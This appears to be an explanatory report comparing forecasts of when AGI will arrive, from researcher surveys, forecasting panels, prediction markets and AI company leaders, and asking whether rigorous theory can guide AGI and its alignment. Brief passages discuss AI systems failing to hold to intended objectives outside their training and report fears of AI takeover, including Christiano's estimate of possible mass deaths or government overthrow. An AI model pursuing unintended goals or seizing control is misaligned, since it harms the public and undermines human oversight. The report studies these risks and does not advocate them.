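# How soon AGI might arrive, and whether rigorous theory can guide the work on it

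## What do AGI, timelines and rigorous theory mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks trained on data, a method called deep learning, and companies improve them faster than anyone can explain how they work. Researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether mathematical and scientific theory is worth pursuing before then. People on both sides of the theory debate tend to defend their position by citing when they expect AGI to arrive.

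### Definitions of AGI, and the dates they give

Most people in the field would accept the rough definition above, but forecasters need one they can check, and they disagree about what it should be. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. One compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability. Another requires AI that can take over nearly all of AI research, and a third requires economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

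The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. Their main term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched the best surgeons but cost more than they do would not qualify, nor would one that beat people at every task but one. The group asks other respondents about the full automation of labour, which is when someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

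In the round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the researchers' 50 per cent date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. The two dates ought to be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart. An older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term HLMI for an easier standard, doing most human professions as well as a typical person.

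A narrower kind of definition concerns only the companies that build AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It need not be able to do other jobs, such as surgery or plumbing. Forecasters care about it because a company with such a system could speed up its own research, and other abilities might follow quickly. The same group's more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work down.

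Under loose definitions of AGI, some researchers think it has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of the 103 researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 said that AGI exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the definition.

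Forecasts also differ in what must happen after the system exists. Sarma and colleagues separate three events. First, a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it. Then people build it into widely used products. Finally, its effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. These events can be decades apart. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads much faster than wiring. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

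### Timelines, medians and quartiles

A person's timeline is a function F(t), the probability they give to AGI having arrived by year t. F never falls, and it levels off below 100 per cent if the person thinks AGI might never come. The median is the year in which F reaches 50 per cent, and the lower and upper quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25 and 75 per cent.

The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, defines AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. The middle half of his probability covers eighteen years, seven before the median of 2034 and eleven after it, and the last quarter has no end date. Most timelines have this shape, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now and could take any length of time. This is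 also a good reason to quote medians rather than averages. If Alexander moved his late cases from 2060 to 2200, his average would rise by decades but his median would stay at 2034.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later just because AGI has not yet arrived. Suppose the 2027 mark passes without AGI, and Alexander learns nothing else in the meantime. That rules out the first quarter of his probability, so he has to scale the remaining 75 points up to 100. Half of 75 is 37.5, so his new median is where his old curve reached 62.5 per cent (25 plus 37.5), about halfway between 2034 and 2045. That is five or six years later than his old median.

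People with a near-term view think AGI will probably arrive within about ten years, and people with a long-horizon view think it will probably take more than about twenty. Alexander holds the near-term view but still puts a quarter of his probability beyond 2045.

Surveys add a complication because they combine many people's timelines into one. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the probability of AGI by given years, and others for the years by which AGI reaches given probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, then merge the curves. The chart in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also has a shaded band for the middle half of the respondents' curves. This band measures disagreement between people, unlike Alexander's quartiles, which measure his own uncertainty. If half the respondents were certain AGI would arrive in 2030 and the other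 half were certain of 2070, the band would be forty years wide even though no respondent was uncertain.

### Rigorous theory

Rigorous theory is work that states its definitions and assumptions exactly, and then either proves results or makes quantitative predictions that can fail.

A textbook result about learning from examples is a fair specimen of the kind that rests on proof. Suppose an engineer tries N candidate models on n examples and picks one of them. Suppose also that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the cases the model will meet later. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the examples by no more than

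√( ln(N/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ set at 0.05, this comes to about 2.2 percentage points. Anyone can check the proof and see that the guarantee no longer holds when the new cases come from a different source. But a theorem can be true and still be useless, as this one is for large neural networks without enough data. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters is one of 2 to the power of 16 billion possible networks, so the formula gives no guarantee until the engineer has more than five billion examples. Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that bounds of this family are loose, but credits them with helping to explain why networks usually do better on new cases when they have trained on more data.

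Scaling laws are the standard example of the predictive kind. A scaling law is a formula that links a model's error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers found these laws by fitting curves to experimental results, without a proof. They still count as rigorous because an engineer can use one to predict the final error of a large training run before paying for it, and the result can show that the prediction was wrong.

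Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, uses "rigour" more broadly than this, and divides it into conceptual, epistemic and operational rigour.

Conceptual rigour means clear concepts. Nguyen's leading example is the word "intelligence". Researchers who tested the language model GPT-4 in 2023 concluded that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said in 2024 that AI systems were not even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks the testers meant the breadth of GPT-4's performance, while LeCun meant planning and reasoning. With separate words for these abilities, the two sides could have seen what they disagreed about. The trouble over the definition of AGI also comes from unclear concepts.

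Epistemic rigour means scientific understanding, which Nguyen divides into reproducible results, predictable behaviour, and explanations of why a method works. Researchers can use scaling laws to make some predictions, but no one has a dependable general test for when an input is so unlike the training data that a network will stop being reliable.

Operational rigour means reliable performance, whether or not anyone knows the reason for it. The typical tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. An engineer can test how often an image classifier identifies animals correctly by running it on photographs it has never seen and counting the mistakes, then fix or replace it if there are too many. This doesn't require a theory of how the classifier works, but the photographs must be well chosen. In one well-known case, classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a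 beach, so a test set full of pastures would have overstated their accuracy. Aircraft engineers also test their products, but they already understand the limits of their designs from theory. Nguyen argues that in AI, testing mostly substitutes for that understanding.

Rigorous theory therefore covers conceptual and epistemic rigour, at least where the work is exact enough to prove something or to make a numerical prediction that could be wrong. A laboratory can do excellent operational work with very little rigorous theory, so critics who call AI research unrigorous and engineers who answer that they test everything may both be correct.

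### Two jobs for theory

Theory might help people build AGI, for instance by showing which designs will work or how to set up a training run. It might also help make AGI safe. Much of that safety work falls under alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

Nguyen thinks building AGI and aligning it call for different kinds of rigour. A developer with a good measure of general ability can train systems to score higher on it, and may reach AGI that way without a scientific theory of intelligence. He thinks alignment is different because it also concerns what a system must not do. Benchmark results only show how a system behaved on the benchmark. A very capable system needs to hold to the intended objective in circumstances its training never covered, and people would have to understand the system to know in advance whether it would. They would also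 have to decide which behaviour to rule out, which is partly a question of ethics. Agent foundations is more basic research, done mainly for the sake of alignment, on the mathematics of how an ideal system would reason and make decisions.

The two jobs also have different deadlines. If trial and error produces AGI before theory does, the builders lose little by not having the theory. But theory meant to make AGI safe has to be ready before people depend on systems they cannot easily correct.

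### The four claims

Views about the date and views about theory combine into four claims, and most of the debate is between people who defend different ones. "Near" and "far" here mean the near-term and long-horizon views. Someone with a timeline like Alexander's gives real weight to both views, and so has reason to care about all four claims.

In the last claim, "serial research time" means calendar time that extra researchers cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before it. A "handoff" is a plan to leave unfinished research for AI systems to complete.

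| Claim | What would have to be true for it to hold |
|---|---|
| AGI is far away, so theory is pointless now | The systems that eventually become AGI will differ so much from anything people can study today that present results will not apply to them. |
| AGI is far away, so theory has time to mature | Results will build on one another over decades and will still fit the systems that exist at the end. |
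| AGI is near, so theory is urgent | Researchers who start now can finish some theory in the years that remain, and the people building AGI will need it and use it. |
| AGI is near, so theory is too late | Useful theory takes more serial research time than is left, and a handoff to AI systems cannot make up the difference. |

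## When do researchers and forecasters expect AGI?

Most published forecasts put AGI between 2027 and 2050. People who run AI companies give the earliest dates. Later dates come from large surveys of researchers and from a panel that also includes economists and policy specialists. Each group uses its own definition of AGI.

### Published AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. The combined median was 2061 in 2016 and about 2060 in 2022. It fell to 2047 in October 2023 and to 2042 in December 2024. Publications differ by a year on the 2022 figure because AI Impacts first gave it as 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

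In 2016 the median researcher forecast was that AGI would arrive in 45 years. If nobody had changed their mind, the wait would have been 37 years in 2024, but it was 18. Nearly all of this 19-year shift came after the 2022 survey round, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between that round and the next. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that ChatGPT's success surprised researchers as much as everyone else.

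Respondents answer on the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so a large war would probably make their dates too early.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the 2023 round. Its 2,778 respondents together put the chance of HLMI at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. According to 80,000 Hours, their forecast reached 25 per cent in the early 2030s. Some researchers gave dates in the next few years and others hundreds of years away.

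The same people expect the automation of every occupation to take far longer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 round gave it a 10 per cent chance within 50 years, 50 per cent within 100 years and 90 per cent within 200. The combined median date was 2164 in the 2022 round and 2116 in the 2023 round, as Sarma and colleagues note, and 2098 in the latest round. It has moved 66 years earlier in two rounds but is still decades later than the date for HLMI.

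One narrower answer from the 2023 survey fits badly with the rest. 80,000 Hours notes that the median respondent gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10 per cent by 2043. Yet the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task, including AI research, by 2047. The same group of experts can give very different answers when questions are worded differently.

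For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' own page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the same final number.

That is a response rate of 10 per cent, down from 15 per cent in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a rival survey with a rate of only 4 per cent. A low rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of invited researchers replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people with strong feelings about AGI may still have been keener to answer.

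AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Their staff see new systems first, and their executives give much earlier dates than the survey's respondents do, so a sample with more of their staff might well have had an earlier median. The answers were also 21 months old when the report came out.

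Cybernews polled 103 researchers more recently, in October 2026, but used a looser definition of AGI. According to Playtech, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years. Together, 66 per cent thought AGI already existed or would arrive by late 2031. Only 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The poll had about a fifteenth as many respondents as the AI Impacts survey, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general, but it is one of the few polls from the second half of 2026.

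### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asks the same panel about AI every month. The experts on this Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also asks members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

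The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people did these jobs in 2025.
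- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is easier than HLMI in some ways, since the system need not do physical work or be cheaper than a person.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

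It would be easy to misread this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. The years apply only if the event happens at all before 2100, so the overall chance is smaller:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in 2057 or 2058, about halfway between the dates in the last two rows. This is an approximation, because it multiplies one median by another, but it means the experts' true median is about seven years later than the headline date.

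The panellists also forecast AGI only indirectly, by estimating the chance that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which that would happen. A vote gives the institute a way to settle a question about a disputed concept. But a panellist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects colleagues to argue about it for five more years, should answer 2045. One who thinks the rest of the panel is too easily impressed should name a year earlier than their own. The definition also excludes any system that a company keeps for its own use, however capable.

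An earlier LEAP question caused confusion of this kind. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute's report first presented this as a 23 per cent probability. That was a mistake, because an expert could be certain that 23 per cent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, and therefore certain that most would not. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum user called titotal helped to expose the error, and the institute corrected its wording. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for a probability, but that probability is still about what experts will say.

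The panel's other answers suggest that its late AGI dates don't come from expecting slow progress in the next few years. METR, a research non-profit, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected a system to succeed on 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups then expect around another twenty years before the panel agrees that AGI exists. They seem to think that a system able to do a day's programming will still be far from able to do all office work.

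The same panellists expect AI to have large effects before then. The institute used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the median of roughly 20 per cent for agreed AGI by 2039. Comparing an average with a median is rough, but some experts evidently think AI could matter as much as farming did without a majority calling it AGI.

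Expert opinion on the panel changed only slightly over the previous nine months. Among people who answered in both rounds, the experts' average forecast on Silver's scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Metaculus and other forecasters

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which the site combines into a community prediction. Its best-known AGI question is about the first "general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists the tests that a single system must pass. It must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine and can send it text, images and audio. It must also complete a difficult physical assembly job, answer questions across many subjects and solve programming problems.

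The forecast has swung a good deal:

- In 2020 the median was roughly 50 years away.
- When 1,499 people had taken part, it stood at April 2030, with the middle half of the probability running from late 2026 to 2038. This comes from an old copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).
- In late October 2025 it was June 2033, with a middle half from October 2028 to June 2045.
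- In February 2026 it was still 2033, with a 25 per cent chance by 2029.
- On the most recent copy of the Metaculus page, from after the middle of May 2026, it was November 2030, with a middle half from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had taken part.

The median moved later and then returned almost to where it had been. The forecast also narrowed, with the middle half of the probability spanning nearly seventeen years in October 2025 and about eight and a half in the latest reading.

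Metaculus also has a question about an easier milestone, a "weakly general" system, with a median of September 2027. On a third question, 357 people gave a median of 28 months from then to a superintelligent AI. Adding the two puts superintelligence in early 2030, oddly before the median date for the first general AI system. This may be partly because the general system needs a capable robot and the superintelligent one may not. The three questions also drew different numbers of people, and adding medians isn't strictly valid.

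Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the AGI question mostly attracts people unusually interested in AI. Other groups of skilled forecasters have given a wide range of dates for much the same definition of AGI. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the median estimate among 33 superforecasters was a 25 per cent chance by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team with one of the best records in forecasting competitions and a strong interest in AI, put the chance at about 28 per cent by 2030.

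In January 2026, Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet money on events, implied a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030. Polymarket, another prediction market, put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9 per cent. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives both figures, but not the rules for deciding who wins the bets.

### Company leaders

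The heads of AI companies mostly speak of a few years. TechBullion collected several of their statements from early 2026, but it isn't a careful source: it gives the median of the 2023 AI Impacts survey as 2040 when it was 2047. Its dates are best taken as rough:

- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AGI would probably arrive within a few years, possibly by 2027.
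- Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February that AI would match people on most professional tasks in 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest.
- Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said at Davos that it would come by the end of 2026 if xAI could expand its infrastructure quickly enough. Musk had earlier said 2025.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave about a 50 per cent chance by 2030. Hassabis has also spoken of 2028 or 2029.

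Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks "minimal AGI" is more likely than not before 2028. He means an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, which is a much lower bar than HLMI. A minimal AGI wouldn't have to match the best surgeon or physicist.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has come closest to saying that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, he hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr carried.

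Early dates help company leaders attract investors and staff. These leaders also know more than anyone else about systems still in development. 80,000 Hours gives their forecasts some weight for this reason, but guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. Company leaders also seldom define AGI. Suleyman's "most professional tasks" and Legg's "minimal AGI" could both come true years before anything that would meet the criteria of AI Impacts or the LEAP panel. Portfolio reports that the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do.

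### People with later dates

Some prominent people in the field think company leaders' forecasts are much too early. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He argues that current designs for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are not close to general ability. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on catastrophic risk, has a median forecast of 2038.

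These dates are later than Amodei's, but they would have looked very early a decade ago. Neither Karpathy nor Ord holds the long-horizon view. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre, said at a conference in autumn 2026 that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports her remark and describes the mood among the AI researchers and company staff at the conference as close to panic.

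Late dates for AGI now appear mostly as the less likely part of people's forecasts. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a median of 2034 but a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045, mainly because he might be wrong about something fundamental and because some capable people consider such late dates plausible. *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, predicts that AI will spread through society at about the pace of earlier inventions. LEAP's experts have a much later overall median than Alexander, in the late 2050s.

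Many sceptics expect a long delay between the technology's arrival and its widespread use. Alexander separately estimates the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than ten. On these numbers, someone who judges AGI by its effects on offices would date it well into the 2040s, about ten years after the technology arrives.

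### How the dates moved in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who publish repeated estimates have changed direction twice since 2023. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows about a dozen of them, along with Metaculus and FutureSearch's own forecast. Its working definition is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch acknowledges that some of the forecasters use rather different definitions.

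From 2023 to early 2025, most of the group moved their AGI dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Amodei, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only one person, Benjamin Todd, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published an update moved their date earlier.

Forecasts shifted again in November 2026. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks, and on 5 November it reported that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with research. Members of the AI Futures Project then put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group was moving in the right direction but warned that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz puts the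 chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who worry about AI takeover used to talk about a decade and now talk about the next few years. A few worry about an even shorter period. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. The article calls his view an outlier even within the AI safety community.

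It is hard to know how much weight to give the November shift. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. The people who moved their dates also belong to a small community whose members read and talk to one another, so ten of them changing their minds is much weaker evidence than ten independent people doing so. But the larger surveys aren't evidence against the shift, because AI Impacts and LEAP both collected their latest AGI dates before METR's report came out.

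### Two early surveys

*How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, reports one of the first expert surveys on the subject, carried out at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The 21 participants were hardly typical, since they had chosen to attend a specialist meeting on human-level AI when most of the field ignored the idea. Most expected human-level AI within the coming decades, but they disagreed strongly about when AI would pass various milestones, and even about the order. They preferred combining many techniques to relying on one, and doubted that a huge increase in funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Companies have since spent enormous sums on a single approach, deep learning.

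Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to reach a wider group in 2012 and 2013, inviting 549 people and receiving 170 answers. Some respondents had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI, others belonged to the Greek association for AI, and 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an even chance of HLMI, in their looser sense, by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

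These dates look similar to the 2042 estimate from the latest AI Impacts survey, but the expected wait has shortened. It fell from about 30 to 40 years in 2012 to 18 years in 2024, even though AI Impacts asks about a much harder goal.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most, and let people choose several. About 48 per cent chose cognitive science, the study of how minds work. Integrated cognitive architectures, designs for a whole mind with separate parts for such things as memory and planning, had 42 per cent, as did algorithms based on how the brain computes. About 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks, and slightly fewer chose faster hardware and large datasets. Many of these experts therefore expected to need a better understanding of the mind, whereas today's leading systems rely mainly on neural networks, hardware and data.

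### The main forecasts side by side

Unless the last column states otherwise, the date is the one by which the person or group gives AGI an even chance.

| Who | When asked | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | Not defined | End of 2026, if xAI expands fast enough |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Not defined | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
| Shane Legg | Recent statements | "Minimal AGI", typical human cognitive abilities | Before 2028, at better than even odds |
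| 103 researchers, Cybernews | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at a well-trained person's level | 66% of respondents expect it by late 2031 |
| Demis Hassabis | Early 2026 | Not defined | 2030 |
| About 1,900 forecasters, Metaculus | After mid-May 2026 | One system that passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics | November 2030 |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
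| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Not defined | About 2035 |
| Toby Ord | Recent estimate | Ord's own notion of AGI | 2038 |
| 1,580 researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | HLMI, every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| 170 respondents, Müller and Bostrom | 2012 and 2013 | Most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI on sale outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
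| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| 1,580 researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

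## Why do the forecasts differ, and how accurate have they been?

Published dates for AGI range from the end of 2026 to 2098. They differ partly because of how the question is worded and who is asked, and partly because forecasters disagree about how AI will develop. The record of past forecasts can settle only part of that disagreement.

### Wording

AI Impacts asked different members of one pool of researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and when every occupation would be automated, and got dates of 2042 and 2098. Because both groups came from the same pool, neither should have better evidence than the other, so most of the 56-year gap must come from the difference between the questions.

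Smaller changes in wording also change the answers. In the 2016 round, some respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and their median answer was 40 years away. Others gave the probability of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 per cent. A forecaster with a settled timeline would give matching answers, since both questions concern the same probability distribution. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

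The eight-year gap between AI Impacts' 2042 and the LEAP experts' 2050 may not reflect any disagreement. Changes within one survey are better evidence of how opinion has shifted, because the wording stays fixed. Both AI Impacts dates have moved earlier in recent rounds, so researchers have become more impressed by AI.

Forecasters would still disagree even if they shared a definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

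### Who answers

The research group Epoch AI has written up a survey that used the AI Impacts definition of HLMI but asked different people. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. The published researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey at about the same time, in December 2024, gave 2042.

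The AI Digest group was fairly junior. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of the whole group gave more than a 10 per cent chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who worry about AI are more likely to read a newsletter about it, so the group's early dates may partly reflect who signs up, though that doesn't make them wrong. AI Impacts has the opposite problem, since it probably reaches too few people from the leading companies.

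Forecasts also depend on which models the forecaster can see, so a researcher inside an AI company and one outside it could reason equally well and still give different dates. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 drew on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, from Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included.

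### From a trend to a date

Forecasters who extrapolate trends have to choose a quantity to extrapolate and the level it must reach. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the Automated Coder forecasts, used to extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Lifland and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this method. Nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. Forecasters also disagree about whether the growth will speed up, and small differences in that assumption can move the forecast date by years.

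In August 2026 the project added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain is the uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the model assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. If u₀ is the uplift today and d is the doubling time in months, then after t months

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

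An Automated Coder arrives when u reaches some level U. Solving for the time T gives

T = d × log₂( (U − 1) / (u₀ − 1) )

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used median estimates of 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and 5 months for the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

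Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 4, not 2 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04, not 2 | 44 | April 2030 |

Each of these alternatives has some basis. The figure of 32 comes from the project's full model, and the 3.5 months and the uplift of 4 come from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value. It is the bottom of the range that METR found in an experiment with programmers, and METR thinks the result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

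The finishing line matters little because the formula takes its logarithm. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The doubling time matters much more, since the wait is proportional to it. Today's uplift matters most if it is close to 1, because the gain then has to grow from almost nothing.

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, or twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic had a model well above its usual trend at the time of the second survey. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that progress was slower.

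Staff probably exaggerate the uplift. The project's partial answer is that if they always overstate it by the same factor, the factor cancels out of the doubling time. It still inflates the estimate of today's uplift. If the true uplift is half of what Kokotajlo assumed, the Automated Coder arrives one doubling later, in October 2028.

METR (2026) criticised the sample size, questions and framing of one such survey, which Anthropic used in a risk report, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind. In October 2026 some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

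Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output cannot have risen eightfold. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of the code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

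The project's full model is more complicated. In it the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI also speeds up the research that produces better AI. Even so, three people using this model got very different results in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
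| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

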